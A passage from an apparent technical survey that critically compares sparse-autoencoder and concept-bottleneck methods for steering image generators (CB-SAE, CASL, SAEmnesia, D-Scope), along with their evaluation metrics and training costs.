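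Kulkarni and colleagues ran a separate test on images with UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that generates a picture from the CLIP embedding of another picture. Here, steerability is the similarity between the steered picture and the 16 images that activate the feature most. Only 11.88% of features were above average on both scores, and 30.84% were below average on both. If the scores were unrelated, 14.4% would be above average on both, so features with clearer meanings were slightly less likely to steer this generator well. For 1,329 concepts they added to both models, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP was 0.06. The LLaVA results are therefore of little use for predicting which concepts will work in an image generator.

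The researchers also counted how many concepts from five lists the first SAE covered:

| Concept list | Concepts | Covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet photographs) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet photographs) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28.0% |

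A concept counts as covered if it is the best label for at least one feature. This rule can miss a concept the SAE represents, because "couch" counts as absent if "sofa" matches every couch feature slightly better. It can also count a concept the SAE doesn't represent, because CLIP-Dissect picks a best label even when every match is poor. The 28% is especially hard to interpret because many common words don't describe anything visible.

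### How CB-SAE adds the missing concepts

The method first adds each feature's interpretability and steerability scores and deletes the features with the lowest totals. Kulkarni and colleagues kept 30,000 of the 65,536 features. A feature can be kept despite one low score, since 0.40 for interpretability and 0.05 for steerability gives a higher total than 0.20 for each.

The next step is to take the user's list of concepts and cross out those that the surviving features already cover. Each remaining concept gets a new unit. With the VLG-CBM list and LLaVA's encoder, this added about 2,200 units. The new units form a small bottleneck beside the old features, and the two parts rebuild the activation *v* together:

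*c* = *E*_cb(*v* − *b*)

*v̂* = *b* + *D*_sae *z* + *D*_cb top5(*c*)

Here *z* holds the values of the surviving features, *c* holds the concept values, and *b* is a constant. Only the five highest concept values reach the decoder. *E*_cb and *D*_cb are single linear layers, so this bottleneck is simpler than the CB-AE that inspired it. The surviving features serve the same purpose as the CB-AE's unlabelled channel.

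The old features stay frozen while three losses train the new layers:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between *v* and *v̂*. It trains both new layers to make up for the deleted features.
- The interpretability loss compares the concept values with zero-shot CLIP's scores for the same images, and trains only the encoder. It cubes the values first, so strong matches count most.
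- The steering loss sends *v̂* back through the encoder, compares the result with the same CLIP scores, and trains only the decoder.

The steering loss resembles the CB-AE's cyclic loss, but unlike the CB-AE's training, CB-SAE training never changes a concept before making the comparison. The decoder therefore learns to preserve the concepts an image already has, which may or may not teach it to insert new ones. The loss raises steerability slightly, by 2.9%.

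### Where the average gains come from

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains over the ordinary SAE of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. These are relative gains, averaged over three models with two metrics of each kind:

| Model | CLIP-Dissect score | Monosemanticity | Steering, other features set to zero | Steering, white image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 → 0.244 (+58%) | 0.517 → 0.556 (+8%) | 0.198 → 0.261 (+32%) | 0.203 → 0.250 (+23%) |
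| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 (+50%) | 0.553 → 0.598 (+8%) | 0.179 → 0.192 (+7%) | 0.177 → 0.189 (+7%) |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 (+59%) | 0.540 → 0.594 (+10%) | 0.642 → 0.659 (+3%) | 0.654 → 0.664 (+2%) |

Monosemanticity measures how consistently a feature responds to one kind of image. It improved much less than the CLIP-Dissect score, whose improvement accounts for most of the 32.1%.

The 14.5% seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper gives LLaVA-MORE's average steering gain as 14.0%, but that is the sum of its two gains, 7.3% and 6.8%. With the correct average of 7.0%, the overall steering gain is about 12.2%. For UnCLIP, the only image generator of the three models, the steering gain is 2.1%.

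A larger issue is that deleting the worst features raises the average without improving any of the others. The results for LLaVA-1.5 show how much this matters:

| Group | CLIP-Dissect score | Steering, white image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Surviving features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

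The surviving features alone would score 0.252 for steering, slightly more than the finished CB-SAE, so pruning explains the entire steering gain. The comparison also favours the surviving features because the researchers selected and graded them with the same kind of steering test. The new units are still useful because they steer better than the average original feature and cover concepts that the pruned dictionary lacked. In the UnCLIP examples, steering them also produced cleaner pictures than steering the SAE's features, which often produced noise.

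### Mapping U-Net features to names with CASL

*CASL* keeps the whole dictionary and learns which of its features matter for a named concept. The researchers trained SAEs on the middle-block activations of several small diffusion models, including one for CelebA-HQ faces. For each concept, they then trained a linear layer that turns the feature values *z* into a change in the activation *h*:

Δ*h* = *Wz* + *b*

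This required 1,000 photographs per concept, but no labels. A CLIP-based loss rewards edits that change the picture the way "smiling face" differs from "face", and a second loss penalises changes to the pixels.

CASL steers with only the feature that has the largest weights in *W*, multiplying its value by a strength α. Suppose this feature has a value of 0.5 on the mouth and 0 on the background, and its weights in *W* are (0.02, −0.01). With α = 128, the activation at the mouth shifts by (1.28, −0.64), while the background stays the same. An edit can therefore start only where the feature is already active.

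The researchers describe this as a causal test of what the feature means, but the shift follows the weights in *W* rather than the feature's own decoder direction. Training could find weights that add a smile through any feature that is active on faces. A successful edit is good evidence that the feature and the weights work together, but steering with the decoder direction would better test the feature itself.

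They measured the edits with a new metric, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). A classifier scores each image for many attributes before and after the edit, and

EPR = average change in the target's score / average change in the other attributes' scores

If the score for "smiling" changes by 4 and the others change by 1 on average, EPR is 4. EPR uses absolute changes, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. It also counts a change in any other labelled attribute as a side effect, including high cheekbones, which a natural smile may well produce.

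On CelebA-HQ, with 32 photographs per attribute and a ResNet18 classifier, CASL had the highest EPR of six editing methods on all five attributes: smiling, big nose, young, beards and blond hair. Its lead depends heavily on that classifier. With VGG16, another image classifier, CASL came first on two attributes, and with a vision transformer, on only one. These are the results for smiling, compared with Concept Sliders and two other editing methods:

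| Classifier | Concept Sliders | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.95 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.33 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| VGG16 | 1.24 | 3.74 | 4.68 | 3.63 |
| Vision transformer | 1.64 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

For "big nose", EPR measured with VGG16 was higher for photographs that had been reconstructed without any edit than for those edited by any method. The researchers advise caution and recommend comparing EPR only within one classifier. The comparison with Concept Sliders is also uneven because the sliders ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while CASL used a generator trained on faces.

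A separate experiment tested how well the chosen features detect each concept. For smiling, a classifier using only the top feature was 67.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and one using the top 16 was 99.3% accurate. However, editing several features at once lowered EPR, and the most precise edits used only one.

### Supervising the dictionary itself

A third approach is to train the SAE's features to match chosen concepts. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) does this to erase objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It starts with an ordinary SAE and assigns each of 20 objects and 50 styles to the feature that already responds to it most selectively. Further training rewards that feature for being active whenever the prompt mentions the concept. Other losses keep the features sparse and discourage object features from being active together with style features. To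 erase a horse, the method multiplies the horse feature's value by a negative number.

They compared this with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE:

| Test on object erasure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier no longer recognises the erased object | 87.16% | 94.65% |
| Classifier still recognises other objects | 85.57% | 91.39% |
| Classifier still recognises the style | 74.14% | 88.48% |
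| Average | 82.29% | 91.51% |

Supervision also simplifies the search for good settings. SAeUron requires testing 210 combinations (30 feature counts with 7 strengths each), while SAEmnesia requires testing only the 7 strengths.

The results are weaker elsewhere. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia erased 63.63% of target objects but preserved only 45.15% of the others. Its average of 54.39% is barely above the unmodified model's 50%, although the classifiers were trained on images from a different generator. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing the single feature assigned to nudity left 47 detections, compared with 18 for SAeUron. Suppressing two features reduced SAEmnesia's count to 9, so one feature had not captured the whole concept.

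Some of the same researchers were later more sceptical about steering with SAEs. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that strong negative multipliers cause visible artifacts with both SAeUron and SAEmnesia, because they produce activations unlike any the generator normally computes, while weaker multipliers fail to remove the object. The researchers instead used the features only to find the patches containing the object, then overwrote those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image. This raised the best average for SAE-based object erasure to 95.33%. Supervised features may therefore be more useful for locating a concept than for changing it, at least when the goal is removal.

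El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder without an encoder in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They give each concept a block of 10 numbers, which have the same learned values in every prompt that contains the concept and are zero in all others. A linear decoder learns to rebuild Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings from these blocks. Replacing the "brown hair" block with the "blond hair" block changed the hair colour in every image they inspected (more than 50), including images with combinations of concepts absent from training, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The method can edit prompts, but it can't detect concepts in a new image because it has no encoder.

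### What users gain and give up

Supervision guarantees a unit for every listed concept, but that unit may not control the image. Supervision also helps little with unlisted concepts. Cassano and colleagues trained SAEmnesia on half of the styles and tried to erase the other half. They succeeded 53.07% of the time, compared with 50.69% for SAeUron.

The labels in these methods are easy to get because they come from prompts or CLIP, but labels from both sources are sometimes wrong. SAEmnesia labels every patch of a picture with the object in the prompt, so a patch of sky behind a horse is also labeled "horse". *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supervises where a concept appears as well as whether it appears, which should reduce this problem. It also keeps a separate set of unsupervised features for everything else.

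CLIP's biases are harder to detect in CB-SAE because CLIP supplies the training labels, names the features and scores them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that CLIP's judgments may not match what an individual image shows. Kulkarni and colleagues trained with a small CLIP model and evaluated with a larger one, and the interpretability gains also held with several other image-text models. The gains therefore probably don't depend on one model's biases, but models trained on similar captioned images could share the same biases.

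Pruning can also discard features simply because the concept list has no good name for them. In the LLaVA SAE, removing a feature with low scores on both measures increased the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as removing one with high scores on both. Many of the deleted features therefore helped the SAE reconstruct its input. Anyone looking for concepts that nobody has named should also keep the original dictionary.

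## Measuring whether steering worked

The choice of classifier can change which editing method scores best, as it did for *CASL*, so it helps to know what each score measures. Papers on concept bottlenecks mostly report concept accuracy, steerability and FID.

### Concept accuracy

Concept accuracy is how often a module's predictions on unedited images match the evaluator's, averaged over all concepts. This average can hide a complete failure on one concept. A module that is 95% accurate on seven of eight balanced concepts and guesses at random on the eighth still scores 89%.

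The bigger limitation is that concept accuracy is measured without making an edit, so a method can predict concepts more accurately and still be worse at steering. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* shows this with chemical substructures, such as a four-membered ring, which software can detect exactly, without classifier errors. A post-hoc concept controller predicted the concepts more accurately than a jointly trained bottleneck on all four concept lists, but the bottleneck was better at adding concepts on three of them. On one of those three lists, the bottleneck succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the controller.

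### Counting successful edits

The usual steerability test comes from Ismail and colleagues. For each concept, they generated images from random noise until they had 1,000 latents whose images a classifier labeled as lacking the concept. They then turned the concept on, generated new images, and counted how many the same classifier labeled as having it. Kulkarni and colleagues started from 5,000 latents and also tested removing each concept.

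Suppose the concept is "smiling" and 48% of a generator's faces smile, as in CelebA. The program has to generate about 1,900 faces to collect 1,000 that don't smile. If the classifier detects a smile in 400 of those 1,000 after the intervention, steerability is 40%.

The test ignores everything except the smile. Here are invented counts for two methods, each tested on 1,000 neutral faces:

| Result of the edit | Method A | Method B |
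| --- | --- | --- |
| Smile added, rest of the face unchanged | 350 | 150 |
| Smile added, hair colour or identity changed too | 50 | 450 |
| No smile | 600 | 400 |
| Steerability | 40% | 60% |

A method can score higher on steerability than one that most people would rather use, a limitation that Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. The score doesn't measure whether the rest of the image is preserved. For example, a broken module that replaced every face with the same smiling stranger would score 100% on adding a smile.

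The cut-off also discards the size of the change. An edit that raises the classifier's probability of a smile from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, while one that raises it from 0.02 to 0.48 counts as a failure. Also reporting the average change in probability would distinguish a method that makes large changes that fall short of the cut-off from one that does nothing.

Ismail and colleagues used the test to compare their bottleneck with conditional generators, which take the wanted concept values as an extra input. CGAN and ACGAN are two such designs:

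| Generator | CUB, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| ACGAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| GAN with concept bottleneck | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion with classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion with concept bottleneck | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |

The paper's claim of up to tenfold improvement is roughly right for some of these comparisons, but on birds the bottleneck GAN scored only slightly higher than ACGAN. Even at the best score in the table, about three in four edits failed. The tests only measured turning concepts on, not off.

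### What FID can and can't detect

To compute FID, a program passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network called Inception-V3. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features that the network computes for each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². This simple version shows two problems with using FID to judge edits.

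FID on edited images combines damage to the picture and the change that the user wanted into one score. Suppose FID used a single feature that is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and half the faces in the reference set smile. The reference mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. An editor that makes every face smile produces a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance from the reference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An editor that does nothing gets a better score of 0.

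FID also compares whole sets of images rather than individual pairs. If an editor took 1,000 faces and returned the same 1,000 in a different order, so that each person became someone else, the FID would be exactly 0. FID is a reasonable check for blur and artifacts, but it can't establish that an edit preserved a person's identity.

Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, object that a single number like FID can't show which attributes a generator gets wrong, or where in the image. Their method uses CLIP to compare each image with two texts, one for a photo with the attribute and one for a photo without it, then compares the distribution of these scores between the generated and training images. It also works on pairs of attributes, which helps detect combinations such as a baby with a beard, even when the generator produces the right number of babies and beards overall.

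They designed this calculation to compare generators with their training data, but applying it to images before and after steering could show which other attributes an edit changed. An earlier CLIP-based score could mislead here because it subtracts the average text embedding from each attribute's embedding. With only two attributes, *p* and *q*, this leaves (*p* − *q*)/2 and (*q* − *p*)/2, which point in opposite directions. If the attributes were "smiling" and "glasses", any edit that raised one score would lower the other, even if it added both to the face.

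### Checking the evaluator

A steerability score is only as reliable as the classifier used to compute it. Ismail and colleagues required every classifier to be at least 98% accurate on real photographs. That is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that 9.5% of duplicate pairs in CelebA have contradictory labels for "attractive". A classifier that gives both copies the same answer must be wrong about one image in each of those pairs, which limits its accuracy on the duplicates to about 95%. The duplicates may not be typical of the whole collection. The same problem affects "wavy hair" and "high cheekbones", and all three concepts are on the eight-concept list.

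A classifier can also be accurate on real photographs but inaccurate on a generator's images. When Xu and colleagues tried to suppress art styles with D-Scope's sparse autoencoders, an existing style classifier recognised the right style in only 9.9% of SANA-Sprint's images and 9.5% of Nitro's. They count a style as suppressed when the classifier no longer recognises it, so with this classifier, a method that did nothing would have scored about 90%.

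Xu and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier for each generator, which raised accuracy to 77.5% and 66.7%, and kept only the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably. As a control, they also suppressed the feature for a different style. With the selected dictionaries, this removed the target style from only 3.5% of SANA-Sprint images and 1.2% of Nitro images, compared with 53.8% and 44.0% when they suppressed the matching feature, so most of the effect must come from the choice of feature rather than from disturbing the activations in general.

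Kulkarni and colleagues compared their automated scores with human judgments for two concepts, using about 100 images for each concept and method. Three people rated each set. When the concept controller steered towards "female", the automated success rate was 26.92% and the human rate was 19.87%. These percentages are consistent with 28 successes among 104 images for the automated evaluator and 62 positive answers among 312 for the raters.

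Most of these edits failed by both measures, but the raters counted about a quarter fewer successes than the evaluator. That is a fairly large gap for a concept people usually agree on. One possible reason is the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which added makeup counts as a change of sex. The gap could well be larger for "attractive" or "high cheekbones", where people don't agree with one another.

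A study of 104 images can reveal a biased evaluator, but it can't rank methods with similar success rates. At that size, a success rate near 27% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Two methods tested on separate samples would need to differ by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Turning a concept on and turning it off

Martínez-García and colleagues propose a more systematic framework alongside their hard bottleneck, VHCB, which treats activating and deactivating a concept as separate tasks. Success rates on the two can differ a lot. For example, a module that makes almost every face smile, whatever the user requests, might succeed at 90% of requests to add a smile and 5% of requests to remove one. The average, 47.5%, would look like mediocre steering in both directions.

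Testing the removal of a rare concept requires a very precise evaluator. Suppose 3% of a generator's faces are bald and the evaluator mislabels 5% of both bald faces and faces with hair. Out of 10,000 faces, it would select 285 that are bald and 485 that have hair. Nearly two-thirds of the "bald" faces in the test would then have hair before any edit, and an edit to one of them would count as a success if the evaluator labeled the edited face correctly. A person should check the selected images before they are edited.

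*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* tests both directions, with 1,000 latents per concept for each. It also measures how often the other concepts stay the same, a check it credits to Martínez-García and colleagues. These are the results for its list of ten balanced concepts:

| Method | Concept added | Others unchanged | Concept removed | Others unchanged |
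| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional generator | 16.1% | 78.2% | 30.3% | 75.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 32.0% | 54.8% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| Concept controller | 18.8% | 66.7% | 39.8% | 64.1% |

All three methods were better at removing substructures than adding them, perhaps because there are many ways to break a ring and few ways to complete one. The bottleneck changed the target concept most successfully but preserved the other concepts worst. Its preservation rates are close to 50%, roughly what replacing the molecule with a random one would give, since each of these concepts is present in about half the molecules. Chemically invalid results may partly explain the low rates, if they also count as failures to preserve the other concepts. Both measures are needed, because an edit can change the target while losing the other concepts, and an edit that does nothing preserves them perfectly.

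Some failures may come from the request rather than the method, because switching on one concept can create a combination that never occurs in the training data. The paper therefore also tried steering towards the most similar combination that does occur. With 35 balanced concepts, this raised the bottleneck's success rate at adding a concept from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered the controller's from 19.0% to 9.2%. For the bottleneck, the share of other concepts left unchanged also fell from 71.4% to 49.3%, perhaps partly because some of those changes were now intended. For faces, a similar test might compare adding lipstick alone with adding lipstick and makeup together.

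### Paired edits in RIEBench

Text-to-image models can draw almost anything, so a fixed concept list doesn't suit them. RIEBench, by Surkov and colleagues, instead uses the paired prompts and feature transfers described earlier. It covers nine kinds of edit, from adding an object to changing the style.

The benchmark started with 450 pairs, 50 for each kind of edit. After a manual check, pairs were kept only if SDXL Turbo had drawn everything relevant in both images and a segmentation model had marked the right areas. This left 296 pairs, ranging from 20 for changes of pose to 47 for changes of style. The selection makes failures easier to interpret, because the generator can draw the target. But it also limits the benchmark to edits that a user could already get by changing the prompt.

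Each edited image gets one score for its CLIP similarity to the target prompt and another for its LPIPS distance from the original image. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to approximate how different two images look to people. Surkov and colleagues varied the number and strength of the transferred features, which produces a curve for each method. The better method reaches a higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS distance. This is fairer than comparing each method at one setting, where a method could win just by making stronger edits.

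SAE features did better than single neurons and a simple form of activation steering on every kind of edit except deleting objects. A common failure in deletion was that the object moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. The simple steering method, which transfers the whole activation of the marked area, was still highly effective, and the SAE results approached its results as the number of transferred features grew.

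LPIPS compares whole images, so it counts the intended change as well as side effects. A perfect change of background will have a larger distance than a perfect change of a small detail, so the curves are comparable only within one kind of edit.

The pairs also share most of their layout, because they use the same noise and similar prompts. This may explain why the benchmark rarely selected features from SDXL Turbo's composition block, even though those features had strong effects when Surkov and colleagues changed them by hand. So a low RIEBench score is weak evidence that a block doesn't matter.

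### Scoring inside and outside the target

Xu and colleagues separate the intended change from its side effects by dividing the image into two areas. Their benchmark has 100 target concepts, 20 each for colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. Each concept comes with ten contexts. Five leave the attribute open, such as a prompt for a rose when the target is a rose in full bloom. The other five contradict the target, such as a prompt for a closed rosebud.

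For each of the 1,000 cases, a segmentation model marks the target object in the unedited image. The target score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target text and a rectangular crop around the object, with a 15% margin on each side. The preservation score is the LPIPS distance outside the object, excluding a 12-pixel border. The crop contains some background, so an edit could raise the target score slightly by changing that background, but the preservation score should detect most such changes.

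D-Scope steers with one feature, which it retrieves using only text. There are two reference methods with more information. The first, Oracle Prompt, simply generates the image again from a prompt that describes the target. The second, Oracle Dense, generates that target image too, and computes the average difference between its activations and the original ones over the marked object. It then steers with this difference in the same way that D-Scope steers with a feature. The table gives both scores multiplied by 1,000, with the best of 15 dictionaries for D-Scope:

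| Generator | Method | Target gain | Change outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANA-Sprint | D-Scope | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| SANA-Sprint | Oracle Dense | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| SANA-Sprint | Oracle Prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| Nitro | D-Scope | 22.6 | 54.3 |
| Nitro | Oracle Dense | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Nitro | Oracle Prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| SANA | D-Scope | 30.0 | 242.0 |
| SANA | Oracle Dense | 34.8 | 219.2 |
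| SANA | Oracle Prompt | 39.3 | 421.1 |

SANA is the slower, multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, and D-Scope reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries for it.

D-Scope's best dictionaries, using a single feature chosen without seeing the target, achieved 86% of Oracle Dense's gain on both SANA models and 78% on Nitro. The average over all 15 dictionaries was 79% for SANA-Sprint, 69% for Nitro and 82% for SANA. Oracle Dense isn't an upper limit, because rewriting the prompt worked better on Nitro. D-Scope achieved only 62% of the gain from rewriting there.

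The strongest argument for steering in these results is that it preserves the surroundings better. Rewriting the prompt changed them more than twice as much as D-Scope did on SANA-Sprint, and over five times as much on Nitro. D-Scope worked best on colours and textures, and less well on changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella.

### Picking the best strength afterwards

For every case and random seed, Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths and reported the one with the highest target gain. A user who has to choose a strength in advance will do worse. Here are some invented gains for three cases:

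| Case | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.30 | Strength 0.50 | Best for this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red dress | 30 | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| Wooden table | 5 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Open umbrella | −5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 8 | 25 |

The best fixed strength gives an average gain of 15, but choosing the strength separately for each case gives 25. The second number would be relevant to a user willing to generate all the versions and pick one, though that user would judge by eye rather than with SigLIP 2.

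Picking the maximum can also make a useless direction look helpful. Suppose a direction has no effect on average, but its score at each of the ten strengths varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would average about 7.7. Real scores at neighbouring strengths are correlated, so the inflation is probably smaller. Testing a random direction with the same procedure would measure this inflation, but the benchmark's only control is no intervention, which scores 0 by definition.

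The 86% ratio is less sensitive to picking the best strength than the raw gains are, because Oracle Dense also gets its best strength in each case. If picking the maximum added 5 points to each gain on SANA-Sprint, the corrected gains would be 28.4 and 33.8, a ratio of 84%. A bigger worry is that SigLIP 2 is used to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result. D-Scope may benefit more from this than Oracle Dense, whose direction doesn't come from SigLIP 2.

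The procedure probably understates how well edits can preserve what they aren't meant to change, because it picks the strength with the highest target gain even when a weaker edit is almost as good and does much less damage. A fairer test would use half of the contexts to choose one strength, with a limit on changes outside the target, and then apply that strength to the other half.

### A minimum set of measurements

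No single test covers all these problems, but a fairly short list catches most of them:

| Measurement | Failure it catches |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels for a few hundred of the generator's images, edited and unedited | An evaluator that misjudges this generator or rewards changes people don't see |
| Success rates for adding and removing each concept separately | Concepts that fail completely, and edits that work in only one direction |
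| The same test with a random or mismatched change of equal size | Successes that come from disturbing the image in any direction |
| Changes in other concepts, in identity and outside the target area | Edits that add a smile but also change the hair or the person |
| FID for unedited images passed through the module, and separately for edited ones | Blur and artifacts, and whether the module causes them before any edit |
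| Results at a strength chosen on separate images | Scores that depend on picking the best result afterwards |

A face-recognition network can compare each face before and after the edit to check whether the person's identity was preserved. Only methods that rebuild every latent, such as the CB-AE, need the FID test on unedited images.

Researchers should run the target and side-effect tests on the same images so that they can count the edits that pass both. In the invented comparison above, 35% of method A's edits pass both tests, compared with 15% of method B's, even though method B scores higher on steerability.

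## Counting the cost of training and use

Kulkarni and colleagues advertise their two methods, the CB-AE and the concept controller (CC), as 4 to 15 times faster to train than the jointly trained CBGM. Training the concept module is only part of the cost of steering a generator, though. A full account has six parts:

| Cost | When somebody pays it |
| --- | --- |
| Training the generator | Once, and the publisher of a public model has already paid |
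| Making a labeller | Once per concept list, and several generators can share it |
| Generating and labelling images | Once per generator, or again in every training run |
| Training the concept module | Once per generator and concept list |
| Tuning | One more training run for each setting tried |
| Steering | Every time a user edits an image |

### Training hours for the CB-AE and the controller

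Kulkarni and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia V100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 32 GB of memory. These are the training times in GPU-hours for CelebA-HQ faces at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Method | StyleGAN2 | DDPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBGM | 50 | 240 |
| CB-AE | 14 | 29.5 |
| CC | 6 | 8.3 |

They also report how many times faster than the CBGM each method trained on all nine generator-dataset pairs:

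| Generator and dataset | CB-AE | CC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAN, CelebA | 3.7× | 30.9× |
| Progressive GAN, CelebA | 5.4× | 20.3× |
| DDPM, CelebA | 4× | 10× |
| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 8.1× | 28.9× |
| StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | 3.5× | 8.3× |
| Progressive GAN, CelebA-HQ | 2× | 6.7× |
| DDPM, CUB | 3.7× | 8.5× |
| GAN, CUB | 3.3× | 21× |
| StyleGAN2, CUB | 3.1× | 7.1× |
| Average | 4.1× | 15.7× |

The figures in "4 to 15 times" are roughly the average speed-ups for the two methods, not the limits of a range. Individual speed-ups run from 2× to 30.9×. The CC's average depends heavily on four very large speed-ups, and its median is 10×.

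Kulkarni and colleagues had working CBGM code only for the plain GAN, so for the other seven pairs they used the ordinary generator's training time instead of a measured CBGM time. The 50 and 240 hours above are therefore the training times of StyleGAN2 and DDPM. This probably makes the CBGM look slightly faster to train than it is, because it also trains a concept layer and computes two extra losses. Only the two plain-GAN rows compare measured times for both methods.

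### With and without a generator

The substitution makes it easy to work out what happens when nobody has trained the generator yet. A post-hoc method then needs the generator's 50 hours as well as its own. The totals for StyleGAN2, in V100-hours, are:

| Situation | CBGM | CB-AE | CC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator already available | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| No generator, one concept list | 50 | 64 | 56 |
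| No generator, two concept lists | 100 | 78 | 62 |

The first row covers users of public models, who save time by spending 14 hours on a CB-AE instead of 50 on training a new generator with a bottleneck (CBGM). The second row covers people starting from scratch, for whom the CB-AE takes 28% longer than the CBGM. For DDPM, starting from scratch takes about 270 hours with the CB-AE and 240 with the CBGM.

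Post-hoc training can still be worthwhile for people who train their own generators, as the third row shows. A CBGM has to be retrained from scratch when its concept list changes, while a CB-AE can reuse the frozen generator, so the CB-AE needs less training overall from the second list onwards.

### What the training hours leave out

Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how long their ResNet18 labellers took to train. Zero-shot CLIP needs no such training, but it roughly halved steerability on the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2.

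The time spent generating images is also unclear for diffusion models. With a GAN, the program generates new images at every training step, so the 14 hours should include that time. For DDPM, Kulkarni and colleagues don't say how many images they saved in advance or whether the 29.5 and 8.3 hours include generating them. They report training for 50 epochs, but an epoch is normally one pass through a fixed dataset, and a GAN that keeps generating new images doesn't have one, so the number of images can't be worked out from the number of epochs.

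Tuning could easily take longer than the final training run. Kulkarni and colleagues tried the CB-AE in four positions in a small GAN. Doing the same on StyleGAN2 would take 56 hours, at 14 hours per position, compared with 50 hours to train the CBGM once. However, the CBGM also has settings to tune, such as its loss weights, and each attempt takes another 50 hours. Quick attempts are arguably the biggest practical advantage of a post-hoc method, because few people get the settings right the first time.

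Human checks are inexpensive by comparison. Kulkarni and colleagues paid each rater $0.05 for a set of ten images, so having three people check 100 images for one concept cost about $1.50. At the same rate, having two people label 300 generated images for eight concepts would cost $24. Paying raters more would raise this figure, but cost doesn't justify relying on the labeller alone.

### Why fewer parameters save less time than expected

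For StyleGAN2, the CBGM has 24.77 million trainable parameters. The CB-AE has 1.64 million (93% fewer) and the CC has 0.79 million (97% fewer). The savings in training time are smaller, at 72% for the CB-AE and 88% for the CC.

At least part of the difference comes from the frozen generator, which still has to produce images for the labeller during training. Unlike the CC, the CB-AE also needs gradients that pass back through the second half of the generator.

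An experiment with sliders shows how misleading parameter counts can be. Chiu, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Text Slider*, timed three ways of controlling a concept in SDXL on the same GPU, an RTX A6000:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Training time | GPU memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute Control | 0.02 million | 26,132 s (7.3 hours) | 24.66 GB |
| Text Slider | 1.53 million | 551 s (9 minutes) | 5.68 GB |
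| Concept Sliders | 4.32 million | 3,226 s (54 minutes) | 9.59 GB |

Attribute Control has by far the fewest parameters but takes by far the longest to train, because every update to the small change it learns in the prompt's embedding requires gradients through the whole diffusion model. Text Slider puts its adapter in the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, so training doesn't run the diffusion model.

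### The cost of each edit

Kulkarni and colleagues timed the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2 on batches of 64 images, again on one V100:

| Use | Time per batch |
| --- | --- |
| Generator alone | 170.0 ms |
| With the CB-AE, no edit | 170.7 ms |
| CB-AE with swapped concept values | 170.3 ms |
| Gradient steering, 10 steps | 181.7 ms |
| Gradient steering, 50 steps | 226.0 ms |

The CB-AE adds almost nothing to generation time. Ten gradient steps add 7% and fifty add 33%, or a little over 1 ms per step for the whole batch. The steps are quick because the search runs only the small encoder, and the generator makes the final image once. Since 10 steps steered about as well as 50 in the earlier tests, most users could use 10.

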